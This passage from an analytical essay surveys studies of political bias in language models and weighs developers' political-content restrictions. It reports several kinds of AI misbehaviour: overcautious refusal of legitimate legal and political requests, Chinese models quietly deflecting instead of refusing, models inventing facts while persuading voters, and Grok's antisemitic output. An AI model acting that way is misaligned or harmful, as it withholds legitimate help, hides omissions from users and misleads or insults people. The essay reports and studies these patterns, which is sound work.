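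In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025), Nadeem, Dras and Naseem looked for political shifts of this kind. They adapted the Political Compass test to Pakistan and had native speakers translate its propositions into Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. They asked 13 mostly older models for an opinion on each proposition and used a classifier to sort the replies into the test's four options.

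Most of the models were on the libertarian left. OpenAI's GPT models were also there in English, but they moved towards the authoritarian end of the social axis in Pakistani languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1-mini reached the authoritarian right in Urdu. Claude stayed libertarian in every language. Answers in Pashto were the closest to those in English.

The differences between languages most likely come from the training text, because different people write about religion or punishment in Urdu than in English. They could also arise because post-training mostly uses English examples and carries over weakly to Punjabi or Balochi. Either way, a more capable model might well give more consistent answers across languages. Only someone who thinks the English answers are right would consider that a solution. For a Pakistani user, it could mean that a slant from American text replaces one from Urdu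 text.

Some of the shift may come from the test itself. The English version was the original Compass, while the other versions were cultural adaptations, so more than the language changed. The scoring adds a further complication. It gives "strongly agree" a weight of 10 and "agree" a weight of 5, with negative weights for disagreement, and multiplies the weight by the classifier's confidence:

score = weight × confidence

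An answer that the classifier labels "strongly agree" with 90% confidence scores 9, and the same label with 50% confidence scores 5. Cut-offs then turn the score back into one of the four options. If the classifier's confidence is lower in Balochi than in English, a strong opinion in Balochi can count as a mild one.

Misreadings could also skew the results in one direction. Nadeem and colleagues give the example of an Urdu answer whose religious language about traditional justice was misread as support for violence. Enough such mistakes would make a model look more authoritarian in Urdu when only its vocabulary had changed. The researchers acknowledge that the Compass comes from Western political thought and may not capture Islamic jurisprudence or tribal governance.

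The paper also reports that models with extra training in Urdu gave more balanced answers. It measures bias as the distance from the centre of the Political Compass, √(x² + y²), where x is the economic score and y the social score. Since random answers also end up near the centre, a low score is weak evidence that a model is neutral, and even weaker evidence that it understands Pakistan.

### How much of this is noise?

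The results for Pakistan raise a general objection to measuring models' values with tests designed for people. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several years of such work. A psychological test assumes that a trait is fairly stable, so someone who scores as cautious today will probably score as cautious next month. Models fit this assumption poorly, because their answers shift with the wording of the prompt, as they did on the Compass. It is also unclear whether "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person.

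The objection is especially serious for comparisons between cultures, because translating a question also changes its wording. If rephrasing a question in English changes a model's answer as much as translating it into Urdu does, the effect of translation is almost no evidence about the influence of Urdu. So one run of a questionnaire isn't enough to show that a chatbot has the values of a particular country.

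Two kinds of evidence are more reliable. One is a difference that persists across hundreds or thousands of questions. Random errors tend to cancel out over that many, so the difference is unlikely to be noise, though it may still reflect a consistent fault in the translation or the scoring. The other is a difference larger than the noise, which a researcher can measure directly by rewording prompts without changing their substance. Variation between replies doesn't help a person who sees only one, however. ChatGPT might have answered Barkin's friend differently on another day, but the reply he got told him to consider cutting off his relatives.

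### Descriptions of political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East without using questionnaires. They selected 3,991 political figures who had Wikipedia summaries in all six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

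Buyl and colleagues first asked a model to tell them about a person, as an ordinary user would. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model the description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". For instance, Claude described Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance, and then rated its description as neutral. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They also tagged each figure politically, for example for support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings for each of the 61 tags.

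The clearest contrast was between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The figures the American models described much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models favoured were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

That contrast combines the language with the developer's country, but each also had a separate effect. Prompts in Chinese produced more favourable descriptions of pro-China figures, and prompts in Russian produced a more critical view of the West. English, French and Spanish gave results similar to one another. Across all languages, Western models gave relatively positive descriptions of figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The largest pattern in the data, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation, was a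 spectrum from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, with the Western languages towards the progressive end.

Models from the same country can also differ, which helps to separate the possible causes. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan favoured those associated with centralised planning and was more sympathetic to China and Russia. Chinese law can't explain this difference, because both companies operate under it. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs for the Chinese market, whereas Alibaba wants Qwen to do well on international leaderboards. American models also differed from one another, with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok at opposite ends of the range.

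The study did not try to identify causes. Each model rated its own descriptions, so a high score could mean that the description was warm or that the model rated a neutral one as warm. A single outside judge would have separated the two, but it would have had its own slant. The models date from late 2024. De Bie told Dolan that the effects may be fairly small in isolation.

A more capable model should get more dates and offices right, but there is no correct answer to how much it should admire a Hong Kong opposition politician. De Bie goes further and argues that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". That seems too strong for at least some faults in biographies. For example, leaving out the reason for an activist's imprisonment is a fault whatever the reader thinks of her politics, and other people can check for it.

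### Refusals in Chinese models

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests substantially more often than models from elsewhere, according to research by Pan and Xu that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. But a high refusal rate could also reflect general caution, so Liu and colleagues tested ten models with requests that were identical except for one political detail.

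One experiment varied only whether a political activity concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse requests about China. General caution doesn't explain this, since a cautious model should refuse just as often when the country is fictional.

The other experiment varied whether a request criticised or supported the government, and whether it could help people act together. Earlier research on Chinese censorship had found that censors often leave harsh criticism online but remove posts that might help people organise. The models likewise refused requests that involved mobilising people more often than requests that merely expressed an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government.

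The models also refused some criticism that involved no organising, although a separate test showed that they could tell the two apart. Their restrictions were therefore broader than the logic of state censorship would suggest. Liu and colleagues had predicted this from the developer's incentives. A state has reasons to tolerate some complaints, because they reveal corrupt or incompetent officials. A company gets little benefit from that information and may face penalties if its model produces banned content, so refusing too much is safer.

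Greater capability can't be expected to remove this kind of restriction, because the models were already able to be more permissive. A more capable model might apply the rules more precisely, answering harmless complaints while being harder to trick into helping with a protest.

When prompted in Chinese, the models more often deflected a request instead of openly refusing it. A user who gets a smooth reply about something else may not realize that anything is missing, which a refusal would have made clear.

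Liu and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the law caused these patterns. Chinese and American models differ in their training text, design and post-training as well as their legal environment, and the overall gap in political refusals between the two groups depended on which models the researchers included. But a legal duty is the most plausible explanation for restrictions so specific to China. The law may also affect models indirectly, since they learn partly from state-controlled media. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that this material makes models portray more favourably the institutions and leaders it promotes. Models trained on Chinese text outside China will also learn from some of this material, even if their developers aren't subject to Chinese law.

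A topic filter on a company's own website doesn't affect people who download the model, but a restriction built into the model's weights during post-training does. The gap between requests about China and requests about other places appeared even in models with downloadable weights, which suggests that some of the restriction is in the weights.

### The same war with the countries swapped

If a user describes an attack by one country on another and asks whether it was a war crime, the answer shouldn't change when the two countries are swapped and everything else stays the same. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models with downloadable weights, using 5,600 pairs of prompts.

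Specialists in international law helped write the 61 invented scenarios, which are set in the future and use made-up place names such as "Eastville". For each scenario, a model had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers in each pair for differences in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. Each of the five got a score from 0 (no difference) to 3 (a significant difference), so a pair could score up to 15.

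Two long answers always differ a little, so the study also needed a measure of ordinary inconsistency. Half of its 32 country pairs were rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine or China and the United States. The other half were controls, made up of real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and fictional ones. What matters is the gap:

gap = average score for rivals − average score for controls

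All seven models had a gap, from 0.50 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B. Abboud and colleagues also reworded the opening sentence of prompts without swapping the countries. Swapping the countries produced more unevenness than rewording did, by 1.24 points for rivals and 0.57 points for controls, so erratic answers alone don't explain the result.

The judge's own bias could have distorted the scores, but a second judge from another company ranked the models almost identically, and hiding the countries' names from the judges had little effect.

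The study included two sizes each of Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of downloadable models, which allows a comparison by size. The control scores here were calculated as the rivals' score minus the gap. The gap for GPT-OSS 120B must be at least 0.50, because that was the smallest of the seven gaps.

| Model | Rivals | Controls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.87 | at most 2.37 | at least 0.50 |
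| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 |

The larger model in each family treated rivals more evenly, which Abboud and colleagues read as a possible link between scale and even-handedness. But most of GPT-OSS's improvement did not depend on which countries were involved. Its score for rivals fell by 1.66 points, while the gap shrank by at most 0.28. The larger model also often refused both versions of a scenario, which counts as equal treatment but doesn't help someone who wants a legal analysis. For Qwen, the smaller gap accounts for about half of the improvement.

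The larger Qwen model did worse on scenarios involving China than on others, and the gap was wider than for the smaller Qwen. Its scores were 2.43 points higher for pairs that included China than for other rival pairs, compared with 1.63 points for the smaller Qwen and at most 0.55 for any model from another developer. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but if the unevenness came from a lack of ability, one would expect the larger model to be less uneven. A choice by the developer, probably made with its legal duties in mind, fits the results better.

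Much of Qwen's unevenness came from rejecting the premise, for example by calling the events factually wrong. The two Qwen models did this for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of rival pairs, whereas the other models did so in at most 2.8%. The explanation may be partly innocent, since a Chinese attack on Taiwan is more plausible than the reverse and a model may be reacting to that. When Abboud and colleagues told the models to accept the scenario as given, the unevenness fell for both Qwen models and for MiniMax M2.7, another Chinese model. Still, a law student given an exam question about a Taiwanese invasion would be expected to answer it.

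Answers were also uneven on conflicts that did not involve China. The seven models' average score was 5.33 for China and Taiwan, 5.24 for Russia and Ukraine, and 4.85 for Israel and Palestine, but only 2.89 for Ethiopia and Eritrea. Heavy news coverage of the first three conflicts may have given models stronger associations with the countries' names, or developers may have added safeguards on those topics. A more capable model ought to be better at setting such associations aside when a user asks for a hypothetical analysis. The experiment may understate how well current models can do this, since the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible and otherwise set it to low. They also tested only in English.

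### Partisan sites in election answers

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so their blind spots depend partly on what others have recently published. In September 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with questions about the American midterm elections. It built the test around six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that look like local newspapers but have political backers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and that the chatbots identified a cited site as partisan in only one answer. In 7.7% of answers, such a site was the only source named in the text.

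If NewsGuard divided its questions equally, each chatbot gave 24 answers, and the published percentages fit that number exactly. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 of its 24 answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 13 each, Claude in 12, Gemini in 10, Meta AI in 9 and Grok in 7. The difference between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but differences of one or two answers are too small to be meaningful. The overall rate doesn't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard chose questions connected with these sites. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

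Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in that period, so the imbalance could arise without any political bias in the models. It could reverse if conservative groups published more.

One conservative has already influenced many chatbot answers about an election by himself. He used AI to build the Ballot Brief, an election guide intended to influence those answers. In Washington Post tests quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026), ChatGPT cited the guide in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief too.

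Missing data is a large part of the cause. A congressional race may get little independent reporting, and a site with detailed pages about it will match a user's question well. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes a test in which NPR, the American public radio network, asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. Sites from the Beacon's network appeared in 19 of ChatGPT's responses, about half of those in the test.

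But the developer also matters, because it decides how its chatbot searches, which sites to treat as reliable and what to tell users about them. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that Google's products avoided promoting the network of sites that ChatGPT cited. Nothing suggests that the law required the chatbots to cite these sites or leave out their backers.

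Greater capability may help more with this blind spot than with any other here. A more capable chatbot could look up who runs a site before citing it. This would have been easy for two of the Alaska sites, because the Juneau Independent, a real local newspaper, had named the political groups behind them in August, the month before NewsGuard published its audit. Even when the owner is unknown, as with the Kalamazoo Beacon, a chatbot could point out that every article promotes the same candidate. It will do these things only if the developer is willing to pay for the extra searches and wants the warning in the answer. The people who build such sites can also use better models to make the sites more convincing.

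Foreign state media are a similar problem. Forum AI's study of May 2026 also found that 35% of answers to foreign-policy questions cited state-controlled outlets such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Star. However, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which reports a test run with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines on false stories from foreign propaganda. The AI answers largely cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. A chatbot can therefore improve on a search engine and still have a serious blind spot. Search engine users choose among the links themselves, while a chatbot has usually combined its sources into a single answer before users see who published them.

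## Are developers' restrictions a reasonable response to real political risks?

Chinese law is the most plausible reason Chinese models refuse so many political requests. American developers have no such legal duty, yet they also limit what their chatbots say and do about politics, usually giving safety as the reason. There is a good case for these limits that doesn't depend on the models being neutral, although it supports some of the current rules much better than others.

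### What developers restrict

The simplest restriction is on the chatbot's own opinions. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude towards written character traits, one of which is to discuss topics such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. The company reasons that a chatbot that argues better for one side, or won't engage with the other, fails to respect its users' independence. These standards apply to Anthropic's own products, but a business that builds on Claude can have it express the business's views within Anthropic's usage policy.

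For persuasion on a user's behalf, OpenAI's rules depend mainly on targeting and scale. In the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) lets ChatGPT write persuasive political content for a broad audience, but not content designed to manipulate the views of a particular person or demographic group. OpenAI's usage policies also ban political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines this as "scaled" campaign messaging, which roughly means material that someone produces in bulk, adapts for different audiences or sends out automatically. The ban applies to every user, including people with no official role in a campaign. In practice, the two sets of rules work out like this:

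| Request | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| A persuasive speech for a candidate, aimed at a general audience | Allowed |
| A summary of polling for a campaign's own staff | Allowed |
| A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Not allowed |
| Posts that use young Britons' money worries to stir up anti-government feeling | Not allowed |
| Campaign messages adapted to groups of voters, even if a person reviews them | Not allowed |
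| A chatbot that talks to voters for a campaign | Not allowed |

Developers treat questions about voting procedures differently, because these have right answers and a wrong answer can make somebody lose their vote. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT gives American users registration deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles them with election officials. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner in Claude that directs users to the same nonprofit's TurboVote service. Google's ordinary search engine was more cautious. When Bernard (2026) tested it for *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, it left out AI answers on elections, although Google's Gemini chatbot gave them.

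OpenAI and Anthropic also try to block impersonation and incitement. OpenAI prohibits fake endorsements and fake letters from voters, and its Model Spec rules out propaganda for violent extremists and content that demeans people for their race, religion or sexual orientation. ChatGPT may still explain what Islamic State is, or quote propaganda to show why it is harmful. If someone asks for a picture of election interference, ChatGPT now draws it in a cartoonish style so that people are less likely to mistake it for a photograph. Anthropic forbids deceptive political campaigns and misleading information about voting, and an earlier version of its policy specifically mentioned inciting people to disrupt elections.

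Not every developer has rules like these. Bernard found no clear elections policy at xAI and cites a San Francisco Standard report that Grok will readily endorse candidates.

### The argument for restricting

The case for restrictions has four premises:

1. A chatbot can plausibly cause serious political harm, by misleading voters or by helping someone else mislead them.
2. Its developer can make the harm less likely at little cost to people with legitimate requests.
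3. Letting the model do whatever users ask is also a decision, and the developer shares responsibility for the results.
4. Anyone who shares responsibility for a serious risk and can reduce it cheaply ought to do so.

If these are right, developers ought to adopt the restrictions that satisfy the second premise.

The third premise implies that a developer can't stay out of politics by adding no restrictions. The developer's staff have already chosen the training text, the raters and the system prompt. If its chatbot writes a thousand letters from invented voters, the company bears some responsibility, because it sold the tool, ran it on its own computers and could have stopped it. The company is less responsible for what people do with a model they have downloaded and retrained.

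None of the premises is about neutrality, so the defence of restrictions can succeed even if the model is not neutral. A newspaper has good reason to reject an advertisement that gives the wrong date for an election, even if its editor is strongly partisan. Similarly, GPT-5.5's lean to the left is no objection to its refusal to write fake letters from voters. But a developer that proves its restrictions prevent harm has not shown that its model is neutral.

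### How persuasive are chatbots?

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from two studies that appeared in December 2025, one in Science and one in Nature.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* study, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. People in the persuasion group rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes on average with one of 19 models told to argue for the statement, and then rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between this group and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

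Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points. An instruction to use plenty of facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Two methods that political psychologists have recommended, reframing an issue in moral terms and "deep canvassing", did worse than the basic instruction.

The study also compared what a larger model adds with what its developer or user can add by other means. Across all the models, the best-fitting line was:

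gain in persuasion = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computing used to pretrain the smaller and the larger model. The predicted gain is 1.59 points for ten times the computing and about 3.2 points for a hundred times. The table shows these gains alongside the other influences.

| Change | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in pretraining | 1.59 |
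| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalising the argument to the user | 0.43 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |

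Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Among commercial models, which developers post-train in different ways, size had no reliable effect. So a larger model is probably somewhat more persuasive, but the choices people make after pretraining matter at least as much.

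Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to pack in facts and 78% under other instructions. David Rand, who worked on both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a bot required to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of good ones. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

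If that is right, a rule against models inventing facts is easy to defend, because an honest persuader would lose little by following it.

The Nature study, by Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues, tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and stick to facts. Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump bot moved almost 4 points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris bot moved about 2.3 points towards her (Science News). In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, people moved roughly 10 points towards the candidate they had favoured less. In all three countries, bots arguing for right-wing candidates made more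 inaccurate claims than the others.

Chatbots' ability to persuade people matters more if they do it better than human campaigners. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and professional canvassers did no better than the debaters. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude gave 14.7 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

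The models' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of a human typist, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. The people in these conversations were poor judges of accuracy. The share of what they heard that was false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had made things up. This supports the developers' case, because audiences can't be relied on to filter out falsehoods themselves.

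### When the model has a side

In all these experiments the model had instructions to persuade. Aldahoul and colleagues separated the effect of such instructions from the effect of a model's ordinary lean. American voters discussed a policy issue with a model that either talked naturally or had a prompt to argue one side. The prompted models shifted attitudes by more than 10 points compared with the natural conversations. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would matter.

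Deliberately biased chatbots and slanted summaries also shifted people's views in earlier experiments. But people resist to some extent. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, their views shifted less when the model's arguments went against their own party.

This is good evidence for restricting what anyone, including the developer, may instruct a model to do. It is weaker evidence for having chatbots withhold their opinions, since models with a measurable lean didn't persuade anyone in ordinary conversation. But most commercial models already avoid volunteering opinions, which may partly explain the lack of an effect. In Potter's experiment, where the models were told to share their own thoughts, voters did move towards Biden. A proper test would compare the same model with and without permission to give its opinion.

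### Fake campaigns and hateful output

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to manipulate public opinion, usually with invented people and fabricated content. Running one takes a lot of writing, which a model can do cheaply. Anthropic simulated the step-by-step requests that someone running such an operation might make, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94%. Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an operation from start to finish without human prompting. With their safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, only Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview, of the models Anthropic tested, completed more than half of the tasks.

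Anthropic adds that even these two would need substantial human direction. But the test shows that capability and restraint are separate properties. The most capable models were the most dangerous without safeguards, and they refused only because of their training and the controls around them.

There is less public evidence about real operations than about simulated ones. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. OpenAI has published regular reports since February 2024 on the abuse it finds, including covert influence operations. But Bernard notes that a recent Google bulletin on influence operations didn't mention any that used Google's own generative AI. This evidence shows that people try to sway elections with AI, though not that an AI-run operation has changed a result. The attempts are enough to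 support the first premise if prevention has few downsides.

Fabricated images and video were a bigger worry before the 2026 midterms. Bernard writes that AI images have become nearly impossible to tell from real ones, and in March 2026 Senator Mark Warner sent technology companies a list of measures against deceptive election content. OpenAI refuses to run political advertisements in ChatGPT, bans the use of its products for mass-produced campaign images and video, and puts a hidden watermark in the images its tools produce. A campaign can still make an advertisement with another company's video generator, and a determined person can remove the watermark. Also, not every AI-made advertisement is deceptive. A cartoon of a senator asleep at a desk may be unfair, but voters know it's a cartoon.

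Grok is the best-known example of what can happen when a developer loosens its rules. In July 2025, after xAI had instructed it to be less afraid of offending people, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, apologised and withdrew the new instructions, which it said had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. This could happen without any change in Grok's skill at mathematics or coding. Hateful posts from a product with millions of users harm the people they insult, even if they persuade nobody. The episode was brief, and nobody has shown that it converted anyone to antisemitism.

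Models with downloadable weights pose a different problem, because the developer can't correct them once people have copies. *The Safety Divide*, a report by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested 17 such models on ten prompts, ten times each. The models produced harmful content in 14% of cases when asked for Holocaust denial material, and in 44% when asked for the addresses of an Ohio city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops, although most of the addresses were wrong.

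ADL also gave each model a "guardrail score" out of 100. Among the open models in the main comparison, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, with 84, and Google's Gemma 3 lowest, with 57. This score is much less informative than the examples. The software looked for words such as "racist" and "bomb", so an answer explaining why a claim is racist could count as harmful, although people reviewed some of the results. Refusals also raised the score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 99 mostly by refusing nearly everything, so ADL left it out of most of the results. GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4o (75 against 94), perhaps because OpenAI designed it to give partial, safe answers where GPT-4o would have refused. ADL describes the study as exploratory.

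### From a real risk to a justified rule

So the premise that the political risks are real is fairly well supported. A particular restriction might still be unjustified, because it might not reduce those risks or might do more harm than it prevents. A restriction should at least reduce the risk it targets, burden honest users little relative to the harm it prevents, and apply equally to all political sides.

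Sending voters to official sources is easy to justify. Their questions have correct answers that both parties' supporters need, and nobody loses anything by getting a link to them.

The case for banning targeted persuasion is weaker when judged by whether targeting works. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual users with their personal data were no more persuasive than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring, and in the much larger British study it added less than half a point on average. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* takes the opposite view of targeting in general, pointing out that it has worked in a variety of settings and that most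 scholars believe it is effective. Still, on the evidence from language models, OpenAI forbids a technique that adds little while allowing the most effective kind of persuasion, which is a general argument full of facts.

Defenders can reasonably reply that targeting lets a campaign tell different groups incompatible things without the groups finding out, which is objectionable even if targeted messages are no more persuasive than generic ones. They can also say that a letter designed to exploit a neighbour's insecurities is manipulative whether or not it succeeds. These are good reasons for the rule, but they concern honesty and respect, so a defender who relies on them can't also cite the size of the persuasion effects.

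The line is also hard to draw. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters who plans to vote for one candidate asks ChatGPT to change his mind. Refusing outright would break the rules, as would tailoring a case against his candidate. In the approved answer, ChatGPT declines to tailor its persuasion, then gives general arguments for the other candidate and information that might interest a parent of young daughters. Many readers would struggle to distinguish this from mild tailoring. OpenAI draws the distinction because otherwise anyone could get around the ban by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

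OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots fits the evidence better, because models have their largest advantage in conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a single written message, and a campaign could hold such conversations with many voters at once.

Any of these rules can fail if people switch to another model. Many organisations could afford to run the small Llama model that matched GPT-4o in persuasion, and they could remove any restrictions Meta had trained into it. A restriction can still be worth having if it stops careless or poorly funded people, but it justifies less inconvenience for everyone else if it does little to stop determined people.

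Anthropic's restrictions on political use were at first disproportionate, and the company later corrected them. Its earlier policy prohibited promoting or advocating for any "political candidate, party, issue or position". Read literally, that would cover a letter to the local paper about a bus route. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), users complained that the broad ban had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Since September 2025 the policy has instead prohibited deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter and campaign targeting.

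Anthropic now tests its models for excessive caution as well as for misuse. It gives them 300 harmful election requests, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Opus 4.7 handled all 600 properly and Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%. Because Anthropic wrote both the policy and the test, the scores show how well the models follow the policy but not whether the policy is right. The design is still good, because a model that refused every request would score only 50%.

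OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages looks harder to justify. It covers campaign emails and texts and applies to everyone, so it seems to stop a few volunteers from using ChatGPT to write even a truthful mailing for a school-board candidate. A well-funded rival can pay a consultant to write one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents, and the ban gives up much of that benefit. Permitting honest messages below a certain volume would be more proportionate, although OpenAI would then have to find a way to count them.

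As written, OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules apply equally to all sides. The Model Spec's rule on targeting, for instance, applies whatever the topic, party or candidate. Such rules can still affect one side more than the other. Bots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims, so a ban on false claims would block more of their material even if the company enforced it evenly. Only testing can show whether models actually refuse the two sides' requests at the same rate.

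### Do laboratory effects carry over to elections?

The effects may be much smaller outside these experiments. Participants in the British studies had volunteered for paid surveys, and those in the Nature study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. In the comparison with human experts, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people will argue with a campaign's chatbot about housing policy for that long without being paid.

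The effects also fade. In the first of the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 rated the same statements again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months.

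People's attitudes can change without their votes changing. Lin and colleagues' chatbots seldom changed how Americans planned to vote. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that such a bot makes people feel warmer towards the other candidate without changing their view of their own.

Defenders of the restrictions can accept all this and still argue that a small shift can decide a close election, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. A campaign could also repeat the conversation shortly before polling day, leaving less time for the effect to fade. And even a small effect that lasts for months is hard to dismiss as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

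Still, these replies support cautious rules better than sweeping ones. The effect was about two points after several months, and it came from a long conversation that most people wouldn't choose to have. On that evidence, it would be hard to defend a chatbot that refused to discuss elections at all. OpenAI says its limits on campaigning are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. That is a sensible reason for a temporary rule, but it gets weaker the longer the rule lasts.

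### Harm or reputation?

Companies also restrict political content to avoid embarrassment, and in the United States they have reason to worry about both parties. Bernard says AI companies are on the defensive against accusations from the right that their models are biased. He recalls that Donald Trump later threatened Mark Zuckerberg with prison over a politically neutral donation Zuckerberg made in 2020 to support election infrastructure. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets Anthropic's neutrality work as an attempt to align Claude with political demands in the United States. heise online's *Model Specs* similarly connects OpenAI's looser rules to Silicon Valley executives' efforts to get close to Trump.

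The timing doesn't fit The Decoder's interpretation very well. Anthropic says it has used traits of this kind since early 2024, before Trump returned to office, although political pressure could still explain why it publicised them in late 2025. A company can also have both motives at once. After Grok praised Hitler, xAI would have had reason to make the same correction whether it was concerned about its reputation or about Jewish users.

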